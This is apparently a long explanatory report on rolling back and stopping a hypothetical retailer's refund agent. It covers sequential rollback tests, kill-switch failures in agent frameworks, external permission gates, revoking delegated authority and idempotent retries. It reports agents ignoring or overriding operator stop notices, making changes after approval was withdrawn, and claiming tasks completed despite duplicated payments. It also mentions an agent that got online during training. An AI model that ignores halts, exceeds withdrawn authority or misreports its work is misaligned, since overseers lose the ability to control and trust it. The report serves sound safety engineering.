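Now suppose that the retailer works round the clock and finds wrong refunds only in a review three days after payment. The test still needs about 93 contacts, but their results arrive three days late. Before the alarm, the faulty version would make about 185 wrong refunds, worth nearly $15,000. If it handled all the traffic, it would make about 1,800, worth $144,000. Starting with a small share of traffic matters most when errors take a long time to find.

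Checking some decisions sooner can remove the three-day delay, which a better statistical test can't do. If employees reviewed ten randomly chosen contacts an hour, they would reach 93 reviews in a little over nine hours, after about 23 wrong refunds.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends watching a new prompt on a small share of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. In this example, the rollout would end before the first review. The paper also advises rolling back immediately if pass rates drop, but doesn't specify how large a drop. Following that rule literally would revert many sound versions, because small drops happen by chance about as often as small rises.

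### Stopping a single run

A firm needs evidence from many contacts to revert a version, but it can stop a single run based on what happens in that run. A mistaken stop also does less harm, because the firm loses one task rather than a release.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, often another language model, to score a run after each step. From a few hundred finished runs, the method learns which sequences of scores are more typical of failure than of success. It stops a new run once the evidence of failure passes a threshold that limits false alarms. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of runs that would have succeeded, within a limit of 40% for the latter. Acting on the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of those that would have succeeded. On a set of maths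 problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) decide when to stop a run by using readable rules, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action, instead of a verifier. They learned the rules from 180 runs of a coding agent and tested them on another 120. The rules stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 13.64%. Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens and raised the success rate among finished runs from 18.33% to 21.59%. With only 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 35%.

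Both methods mainly save computation, and their false-alarm rates would be high for customer service. They may also act too late to prevent an external effect. Chen and colleagues' monitor could not intervene before the fiftieth step, by which time a refund agent would usually have paid. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also uses CUSUM alarms to monitor runs in progress. Such monitors could also help operators decide whether to pause or revert a version, since a sudden rise in stopped runs suggests a problem affecting all runs.

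### What release tools do

Some commercial tools already use sequential tests. LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, settings that turn a capability on or off without deploying new software. Its guarded rollouts, which also cover agent configurations, raise the new version's share of traffic in steps while comparing its metrics with the old version's. According to LaunchDarkly, the tool recalculates the results about every ten seconds. It reports a regression when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the worse side of zero. The customer decides beforehand whether a regression triggers a notification or an automatic rollback.

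The tool also rolls back in two other situations, even if the customer has turned off automatic rollback. One is when the split of users between the versions doesn't match the planned split, which makes the comparison unreliable. The other is when too few users have tried the new version for the tool to detect a regression. A little-used agent could therefore lose a good update.

In January 2026, LaunchDarkly replaced its Bayesian method, which estimated the probability that the new version was worse. Cook (2026), in *Sequential Testing for Guarded Releases*, explains that repeated checks could trigger false alarms as customers ran longer rollouts with more metrics. The new method combines sequential testing with a correction for watching several metrics at once. Cook calls the drop in false alarms dramatic but gives no figures, and acknowledges that detection is sometimes slower.

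If any of the retailer's seven metrics can halt the version, and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the overall rate could be as high as 7%. The retailer can keep the overall rate to 1% by lowering each metric's rate to one-seventh of 1%, but this raises the threshold from ln 90 to ln 630. Detecting the faulty refunds then takes about 135 contacts instead of 93.

Uber described an earlier system that tested new app features sequentially and continued or reverted the rollout without waiting for an engineer. It monitored crashes, freezes and steps such as requesting a trip. Large faults show up quickly in such tests, but ruling out small ones takes far more data. For one typical metric, the system needed about 18,000 users to rule out a change of more than 3% with 90% confidence. At 500 contacts an hour, the retailer would need 36 hours to reach that number, even if it included every contact.

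Volume also explains much of Netflix's speed. Lindon and colleagues' sequential tests found one fault in 11 seconds and another in 65 seconds. The earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The researchers chose these two cases to demonstrate the method, and the tests alerted developers but did not revert the software.

AWS advises firms to trigger an agent's rollback either by manual approval or by an alarm when quality crosses a threshold. It warns against basing the decision on noise but leaves firms to choose the test and threshold. Product pages like these are good evidence of which triggers a firm can set, but weak evidence of how well those triggers work. Surveys are needed to find out why firms withdraw their agents.

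### Weighing a needless rollback against continued harm

The retailer's 1% false-alarm rate and 10% miss rate were choices, and the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the version is faulty, given the evidence so far. Let *H* be the extra harm it does per hour compared with the old version, *t* the hours until the next decision, and *C* the cost of a needless rollback, including staff time and the lost benefits of the new version. Rolling back now has the lower expected loss if

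*p* × *H* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H* × *t*).

*H* should include the cost of repairs and any harm that repairs can't undo, so irreversible actions raise it. The faulty refund agent makes two more errors an hour than the old version. Suppose a needless rollback costs $640 and the retailer reviews its decision every hour.

| Cost of each error after repair | Extra harm per hour | Roll back if *p* exceeds | Wald score needed |
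|---|---|---|---|
| $10, because staff can recover the refund | $20 | 97% | 5.7 |
| $80, because the refund is lost | $160 | 80% | 3.6 |
| $1,280, because the agent disclosed private information | $2,560 | 20% | 0.8 |

The last column assumes that one in ten new versions is faulty and that each kind of error occurs at the same 1% and 5% rates as the wrong refunds. For the disclosures, a single error in the first 20 contacts would justify a rollback. For refunds that staff can recover cheaply, even the ln 90 threshold is too low.

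The rule leaves out the value of what the firm would learn by waiting, and nobody can put a precise price on a disclosed address. It is still useful because the costs in the table differ so much that rough estimates are enough to tell them apart.

Safeguards can worsen overall results when errors do little harm. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their system with simpler policies on 13 streams of data. When retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary test, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. When retraining was weighted more heavily, their full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within certain ranges of that weight. Every wrong prediction counted equally in these experiments and none caused lasting harm, so the results have little bearing on agents that make payments or send messages.

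### The case for automatic triggers and for human ones

An automatic trigger acts quickly at any hour. It also commits the firm to a threshold before the rollout, which makes the decision to revert harder to dispute. Someone who has spent weeks on a new version may otherwise keep delaying that decision, and LaunchDarkly lets staff dismiss an alert and continue. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, recommends specifying the guardrails, the data that will reveal a breach, the rollback action and the allowed response time.

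People are better than statistical rules at judging quality that is hard to count. A new version might write clearer replies but promise too much, or issue more wrong refunds but wrongly refuse fewer customers. Written rules can settle some of these conflicts. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes a rule under which a change is released only if it improves at least one chosen metric, stays within a set margin on every guardrail metric, and shows no sign of deterioration. The experiment must also pass validity checks.

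This rule is cautious, and each added guardrail makes it more so. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has about a 33% chance of passing all five of five tests and an 11% chance of passing all ten of ten. Spotify compensates with larger samples, which an agent with 50 contacts an hour may take weeks to collect. Someone also has to decide how many wrong refunds to accept in exchange for wrongly refusing one fewer customer, because the rule can't determine that.

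People are also needed because reverting can be unsafe, for instance when the older version can't read newly saved data. LaunchDarkly's rollback leaves dependent flags unchanged, so an old prompt could run with new tools, a combination nobody has tested.

### Knight Capital

The trading failure at Knight Capital in 2012 supports both arguments. The SEC found that from about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails naming the error, all before the market opened at 9:30 and before any harm was done. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

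After the market opened, the unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool that sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but no procedure for halting the faulty order router.

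Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. If a needless halt had cost $1 million, the expected-loss rule would have justified halting once the probability of a fault passed 9%, even if the staff could reconsider the decision every minute. The staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and made the losses worse by removing the new code. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

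An automatic halt at the $2 million limit would probably have prevented most of the loss, but automatically reverting to the previous version could have repeated the staff's mistake more quickly.

### Automatic pause, human decision

A firm can therefore automate the pause and leave a person to decide whether to revert or resume. A pause is usually cheaper than a rollback, so it takes less evidence to justify. If a needless pause costs the retailer $160, then under the expected-loss rule it should pause once a fault is more likely than not. If one new version in ten is faulty, that threshold is a score of ln 9, about 2.2. The faulty version would reach it after roughly 53 contacts, or a little over an hour, and would have issued two or three wrong refunds by then. Under the fair-bet argument, at most one sound version in nine would ever reach it.

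The firm has to define what a pause does. During a canary test, the old version is still handling most customers, so it can usually take the rest. After a full release, the retailer might let the agent keep answering questions but send every refund to an employee. That works only if the stop command reaches the agent and there are enough trained staff.

Someone also needs the authority to act, and emailing a group is not enough, as Knight's 97 messages showed. Lonkar recommends naming both the condition for stopping an agent and the person or body entitled to stop it. If nobody responds, the agent should stay paused, provided customers can get help another way.

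Sadeghian and colleagues' system sets conditions for resuming that depend on the cause of the rollback. After a rollback for corrupted data, it blocks retraining until the data are clean or a long time limit runs out. After a rollback for poor quality, it allows an earlier restart in an emergency. The firm shouldn't reset the statistical score to zero each time it resumes, because every reset would let a faulty version do more harm before the next alarm.

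Besides checking the score, the retailer's reviewer can read the two or three wrong refunds. If they all cite the same nonexistent rule, the new version is almost certainly at fault, even though the score is still well below 4.5. If one came from an employee's typing error and another from a late delivery record, the reviewer can correct them and let the rollout continue.

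## Tests of whether kill switches stop an agent's actions

Pausing the retailer's refund agent may not stop every refund. A refund request passes from the model to the program that runs the agent, sometimes into a queue, and finally to the payment provider. If the stop command reaches only the agent's program, a queued refund can still go out minutes later.

### Ways to stop an agent

The controls below run from narrow to broad. Sub-agents are agents that the first agent starts to do part of its task.

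| Control | Work in progress | Queued jobs | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag that disables one tool | Calls already sent go through; the agent carries on with its other tools | They run unless the queue's software checks the flag first | They keep the tool unless they read the same flag |
| Read-only mode | The agent can look things up and reply, but can't start new changes | Changes queued earlier run unless the queue's software checks the mode | They can still make changes unless the mode covers them |
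| Circuit breaker on spending or volume | Payments already under way can push the total past the limit | They stop at the limit if they count towards it | They escape the limit if each has its own budget |
| Ending the process | The agent stops wherever it was, perhaps between paying and recording the payment | A queue on another machine keeps them, and another process may run them | Those running elsewhere continue |
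| Withdrawing credentials | The next call that needs the credential fails; requests the provider has accepted may go ahead | They fail if they need the credential when they run | They continue if they have credentials of their own |
| Gate before every external effect | The agent can keep computing, but no new effect gets out | The gate refuses them when they try to act | The gate refuses them too, if they have to use it |

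The retailer's agent can still tell customers where their parcels are when its refund tool is switched off. It may also keep promising refunds it can no longer issue, so the disabled tool should return a message saying that an employee now handles refunds. Read-only mode works only if someone has correctly labeled which tools make changes.

A circuit breaker has to reserve the money before each payment. Otherwise, sub-agents that check the total at the same moment can together exceed the cap. Suppose the cap is $1,000 an hour, the agent has paid out $880, and ten sub-agents check at once. Each finds room for an $80 refund, and the total reaches $1,680. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, warns of a similar problem with caps on model costs. If the program that runs an agent checks the cap only after each model reply, it can overshoot the cap while tools are running.

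Ending the agent's program may leave its tools running. In Joshi's own program, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and finished. Ending the whole group of processes avoids this but loses partial work. Joshi also notes that stopped work can start again if someone clicks "allow" on an approval request still on the screen, or if a restart treats a deliberate stop as a crash and resumes the task.

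Many built-in cancel commands do not guarantee that an agent stops. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the documentation and code of seven agent frameworks and protocols. Under the Model Context Protocol, software that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel them all. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue working on it. CrewAI has limits on time and repetitions but no stop command.

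### Four ways a stop can fail

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what kill switches do in six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five are for Python: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

The tests used short scripts instead of a language model because the framework handles pausing and cancelling. In each script, a tool wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan defined the failures in advance, so the log showed whether one had occurred.

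The first failure occurs when actions run in parallel. Suppose an agent asks for approval to pay a refund and, in the same step, sends the customer an email. The framework pauses the refund but not the email. An employee who then rejects the refund can't recall the email. This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

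Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval request. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the request ran during the pause, but none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did.

The second failure is repetition. After an approval, LangGraph and LangGraph.js restart the paused step from its beginning, so if the agent paid a refund earlier in that step, it pays it again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. Three other frameworks keep a record of completed work and avoided the repetition.

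In the third failure, the framework reports that a cancelled run has stopped, but a tool on a separate thread finishes its work anyway. This happened with blocking tools, which occupy a thread until they are done, in all five Python frameworks. Asynchronous tools, which regularly hand back control, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them but kept running in LangGraph.js.

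The fourth is an action that takes effect after a timeout. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after the timeout was reported. OpenAI's framework cancelled asynchronous tools correctly and gave an error if a developer tried to set a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool finished, then reported a timeout even though the action had taken effect.

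| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Earlier action repeats on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
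| CrewAI | No pause to test | Not tested | Yes, with blocking tools | After the deadline, but before the timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with asynchronous tools | Yes |

Some frameworks avoid the later failures, so better design can prevent them. Switching to more crash-resistant software helps only partly. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records completed steps so that long jobs can survive a crash. It prevented the repetition but not the other three failures. Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee that other branches will pause while one waits for approval.

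Users have reported some of these problems. Khan found 13 incidents on the public issue trackers of three projects, including repeated steps and cancelled work that ran to completion. Khan found no reports there of a parallel action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve, so the evidence for that failure comes from tests.

### How often live models trigger the first failure

A parallel action can run despite the kill switch only if the model requests two actions at once. Khan measured how often models do this by connecting four live models to LangGraph and giving them three tasks that had previously led to such requests, with 300 runs per model.

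| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the approval pause | With the external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model requested the consequential action alongside a harmless lookup, the action took effect during the pause. The test's design made this almost certain, because it always ran the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request. The useful figure is how often models make such paired requests, which varies widely by model and task. GPT-4o produced similar totals with LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

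The three tasks overstate how often agents pair a consequential action with a harmless lookup in ordinary work. Khan also recorded 431 turns on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Of the 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action, none also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 batches where it requested any. On five other tasks that each needed two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs.

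A refund agent often both pays the customer and sends a confirmation email. If it requests both actions together, the framework sends the email even while the payment is waiting for approval. The models in this experiment are older than today's best, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the framework handles a paired request the same way with a newer model.

### A gate outside the framework

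Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the agent. Just before a tool acts, it asks the gate for permission, and it goes ahead only if the gate answers "release". Each request carries the run's identifier and an idempotency key for the action. The gate follows four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing a rejected action, however often the agent resubmits it.
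- It releases each action only once.
- It refuses every later request from a cancelled run.

The frameworks still mishandle pauses and cancellations, but the gate stops the resulting requests. It blocked the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks. In 20 simulated retail conversations, it also let through all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

The repair works only if every external effect passes through the gate. A single tool that contacts the payment provider directly can still pay refunds after a stop. The connecting code is about 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it is a much larger job, so Khan also used Linux network controls that let a tool's process reach only the gate. A tool that a developer forgot to connect then fails with an error instead of paying unnoticed. Tools that act through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

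The gate can't recall an action it has released. Its third rule also makes a duplicate less likely than an omission. If a tool crashes after receiving a release but before paying, the gate refuses the retry as a duplicate, and someone has to find out whether the customer got the money. A payment with two stages, such as reserving an amount and then collecting it, needs a separate request for each stage, and the gate can't guarantee that both happen. Khan designed both the tests and the gate, so independent trials would be valuable.

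### Asking an agent to stop

A gate works whether or not the model cooperates, whereas telling an agent to stop relies on it to obey. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested stop instructions on agents doing a routine health check of a server. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that an operator had halted the work and that it should issue no further commands.

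GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of their 40 runs. In half of the runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and all 20 agents acknowledged it but finished the remaining checks anyway. In a later test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini again never stopped.

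An agent that ignores a stop notice in a command's output may be behaving correctly. Agents are supposed to treat such output as data rather than instructions, because otherwise anyone who could edit a web page or file could give them orders. A stop request should therefore come through a channel the agent has reason to trust.

Munirathinam then compared asking the agent to stop with forcing it to stop. Software around the agent checked each tool result for the halt notice and ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, while asking stopped 28 of 120. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the software ended the run regardless of how the model responded. The experiment mainly confirmed that the software worked with six real models and never stopped a run without a notice.

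Newer models respond better to a clear notice. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) withdrew approval for a change, or altered another condition for it, while agents were working. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and other conditions still held. Each model had 36 runs without a notice and 36 with one.

| Model | Unauthorised changes without a notice | With a notice |
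|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining cases, the agent had sent the change before the notice could reach it, so even a fully obedient agent could not have stopped in time. A tool that let agents check whether their approval still held was less dependable than a notice. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in almost every run, but Sonnet 5.5 still made 22 unauthorised changes. A firm can use a stop notice to have the agent explain the interruption to a customer, but the notice is not a reliable way to stop the payment.

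### Checking authority at the commit point

An agent may read an approval, spend a few minutes preparing, and act after a supervisor has withdrawn it. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval and committing the change in a single indivisible operation. The check confirms that the approval is still valid, the facts behind it haven't changed, any earlier steps are complete, the request matches what the supervisor approved, and nobody has cancelled this branch of the work.

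All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund on version 7 of an order. The order changes to version 8, and a second supervisor approves a refund on that version but then withdraws the approval. A careless check would allow the refund because one approval is valid and the other matches the current version, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

In one experiment, agents fixed a bug in a program and tried to publish the result after the owner had withdrawn permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had four attempts each. All 12 attempts succeeded when the publishing service checked only that the files hadn't changed, but none succeeded when it also checked that the agent still had permission. In 11 of those 12 blocked cases, the agent then published to a test site instead, which its instructions allowed.

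The check is harder when one company runs the approval system and another handles the payments. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a short-lived reservation for one exact action, and the payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. If the supervisor withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still happen until the reservation expires. With a five-minute reservation, a stop can take up to five minutes to have full effect.

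### Withdrawing authority from delegated work

A long-running agent may have passed work to other agents, scheduled jobs or obtained more credentials. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a firm that has cancelled a task, revoked the original credential and watched the process exit. However, a queue has already accepted a message that a remote worker can still use to complete a reservation. The firm's three observations are correct, but they don't show that the task can no longer act.

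Zhu and Wang retire one source of authority rather than shutting down everything the agent started, because another department may have authorised the same worker. The controller first stops issuing new permissions under that authority. Each outside service then blocks further actions that rely on it and reports what it had accepted before the block. The controller also accounts for messages in transit between services. A shared worker may continue only after switching to a different, valid authorisation.

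The procedure has three possible results: the old authority can cause no further actions, it can still cause them, or nobody can tell. A timeout never counts as success. If an outside company can't report what it has accepted or block later actions, the result stays "nobody can tell".

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 prepared cases, all of which gave the expected result. In both cases that used cancellation alone, a late action got through. One also got through when authority was withdrawn without barriers at the services, but adding the barriers stopped the same kind of action. The tests used local software and no real outside companies, so they show that the logic works, but not whether a payment provider would supply the reports the prototype needs.

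### Stopping one agent or the whole team

Other agents may already have used a faulty agent's output by the time an alert comes. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart home where a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule and a separate agent controlled two other devices. The figures are averages from runs in which the alert came after the assistant had begun using the schedule.

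| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands afterwards | Correct commands from the separate agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the planning agent's output | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Trace the schedule and stop only what used it | 0 | 10 |

In this case, tracing did no better on commands than stopping the team. Tracing's advantage is that nobody has to know the boundaries of the problem beforehand. Clearing the queue would have achieved little because the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when an alert came.

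Tracing also needs records that arrive quickly. In a stress test with 63 agents, the records reached the controller tens of seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harmful actions. A retailer with a few agents could reasonably stop them all and restart the healthy ones later.

### Using the switch

In September 2026, an alert flagged an OpenAI agent during a training run, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

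In two and a half hours, the retailer's faulty version would pay about six more wrong refunds. The person who receives the alert therefore needs both access to the switch and the authority to use it. Since a mistaken pause usually does limited harm, many employees can be allowed to stop the agent, but only a few to restart it. The agent's own credentials should not give it access to the settings for its limits or switches. Khan's gate requires a cryptographic code with every approval or rejection, which proves that the decision came from someone with the secret key, but not that the decision was good.

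The firm also has to decide what happens if the control breaks. A control fails closed if its failure blocks actions, and fails open if its failure lets them through. A refund tool that can't reach the flag service may fall back on a stored setting, and if that setting is "on", the switch has failed open. Khan shut down the gate during a session, and the tool correctly refused to act. After a restart, the gate still recognised an action it had released before the shutdown. Failing closed is sensible for payments, but the gate then has to be reliable, because an hour's outage at the retailer would hold up every refund among 500 contacts.

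Stopping halfway can cause new mistakes. If the process ends after the agent pays a refund but before it updates the order, an employee may see the refund listed as unpaid and pay it again. The agent can stop right away if it hasn't yet made the payment, but if it has, the program should record the payment before stopping and hold back the email. Joshi recommends logging each action before it starts, so that after a crash the record can be marked "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Repairing the interrupted refund is a separate task.

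A rehearsal should stop the agent while it waits for an approval, during a tool call, and between a failed call and the retry. Joshi recommends repeating the most timing-sensitive tests 30 times, and reports that one stop test failed once in 10 runs and no one found the cause. Even after 30 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

The retailer can rehearse a stop with test payments, wait longer than its slowest retry, and then count the payments in the provider's records. The agent's screen is weak evidence that payments have stopped, as the Ctrl-C test showed. The drill should also include the automatic stop and the employee who would take over if it failed.

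### Vendors' claims and their critics

Vendors describe these controls in terms that can suggest a complete stop. According to LangGraph's documentation, as quoted by Khan, its approval feature can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A developer could reasonably take this to mean that the whole workflow pauses. Sellers of feature flags promise that a firm can turn off a capability. This is true for new calls that check the flag, but neither this promise nor LangGraph's description covers a payment already on its way.

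Some critics doubt that a kill switch can work at all. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports the objection that large models run in data centres around the world, built to survive the failure of any one part, and that a company may not control all of them. This is a serious objection to plans for shutting down an advanced model everywhere, but much less serious for a retailer, which only needs to stop its own refunds and can do so while the model keeps running for other customers.

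The more relevant criticism is that actions can still be under way after a firm presses a kill switch and sees a confirmation. Khan's tests support this criticism for common frameworks. They also support a more limited claim in the vendors' favour, that a control placed directly before the external effect can reliably block new actions if nothing bypasses it.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

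Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. An agent that halts after making a payment but before recording it would probably not be in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

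These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary refund agent is probably in neither group, so the retailer's reasons for having a working switch are mainly practical.

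American proposals focus on the most advanced or dangerous systems. Stan describes a House bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave control of the switch to the companies. A senator blocked the Senate bill in September 2026. That month, California's governor signed an order directing the state to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests.

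## Tests of whether agents can repair half-finished work

A stop or a network fault can leave a refund half done, with the money paid out but the refund still marked as unpaid on the order. Before the agent or an employee can repair it, they have to find out which steps took effect.

### The lost acknowledgement

Suppose the retailer's agent asks the payment provider to refund $80. The provider pays, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives, and the agent gets only a timeout error. It would have gotten the same error if the request had never reached the provider, or if the provider were still processing it. The agent therefore risks paying the customer twice if it tries again, and not at all if it doesn't.

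Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, which works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a key for this refund, such as "order-5517-refund-1", and saves it.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The provider has no record of the key, so it pays the $80 and stores the key with the result.
4. The confirmation never arrives, and the agent's software sends the same request with the same key.
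5. The provider finds the key in its records, pays nothing and returns the stored result.

If the provider ignores keys, it treats the repeat as a new refund and pays again. The key also has to stay the same across attempts, because the provider treats a new key as a new refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a further safeguard at the payment company Stripe, which rejects a repeated key if the details have changed. This prevents a retry from paying out a second, different amount under the old key.

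### Checking before trying again

Without a key, the agent can look in the provider's records and try again only if the refund is missing. Li tested this in 25,930 runs, with nine models and six simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The models had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When a service had carried out the request but its reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked the records first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs.

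When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original went through as well.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. An agent that always completes its task within a time *T* when its first request is lost must resend that request before *T* runs out. If the first request did arrive but the provider takes longer than *T* to pay, the agent sees the same thing until the payment as it would if the request had been lost. It therefore sends the second request, and the customer gets two refunds. A better model can't avoid this, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet.

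Waiting helps if the provider guarantees how long a request can take. In one test, every delayed request took 90 seconds, and waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. In another, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting up to an hour worked in only 84% of runs and stretched the average task to 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

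The models readily used keys when they could. Making every service accept keys, with no other change, cut duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs with a fault. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". The retailer can prevent both mistakes by having its software, rather than the model, create and store the key.

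Being able to look up an action's status can make agents more likely to repeat the action if the information is out of date. The strongest models duplicated 28–31% of the actions they could look up but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person, who in the test always knew the answer.

An agent's report doesn't reliably show whether it has acted twice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the retailer has to check the provider's records for second payments.

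### What UndoBench measures

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested lost acknowledgements in longer business tasks. The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight domains: cloud services, customer records, databases, Git version control, messaging, payments, storage and support tickets. The main study used 12 workflows held back from development, two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), two agent frameworks and three recovery methods. Repeating each combination 20 times produced 2,880 pairs of runs.

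Both runs in a pair started from the same state with the same random settings. One ran normally. In the other, an outside service made a change, but the agent never received the confirmation. The agent counted as recovered only if it finished the task with every required change made exactly once.

The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. With the fault, they completed 39.03%, but this figure combines two problems: some agents couldn't recover, and some couldn't have done the task anyway. One storage task failed in all 240 normal runs, so its failures say nothing about recovery. Sah and colleagues therefore count only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

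recovery rate = pairs that succeeded both with and without the fault / pairs that succeeded without it = 1,124 / 2,406 = 46.72%.

An agent that looks reliable in ordinary testing may thus fail more than half the time after one lost message.

The simplest recovery method, naive retry, resent the request up to three times after any error and duplicated an external effect in 53.33% of its trials. This figure reflects a fixed rule in the software, not the model's judgement. In Li's tests, the duplicate rate rose to a similar 50% when software retried before the model could see the error. The retailer should therefore check whether the code connecting its agent to the payment provider retries automatically.

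### Why keys helped payments but not much else

Recovery rose from 40% with naive retry to 100% with idempotency keys on a subscription renewal, and from 65% to 100% on an international wire transfer. Both payment services recognised the keys and ignored the repeated requests.

Across all 12 workflows, keys raised recovery only from 42.77% to 53.49%. The agent's software attached a key to every change, but only three of the services recognised them. Three others were safe to repeat for different reasons; Git, for example, blocks duplicate release labels. The remaining six had no such protection, and on five of them, retrying with a key still duplicated the effect in all 400 trials.

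The overall advantage of keys was not statistically established, because the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from zero to 24 percentage points. The study had thousands of runs but only 12 workflows, and repeating a workflow gives little evidence of how keys would perform on a different one.

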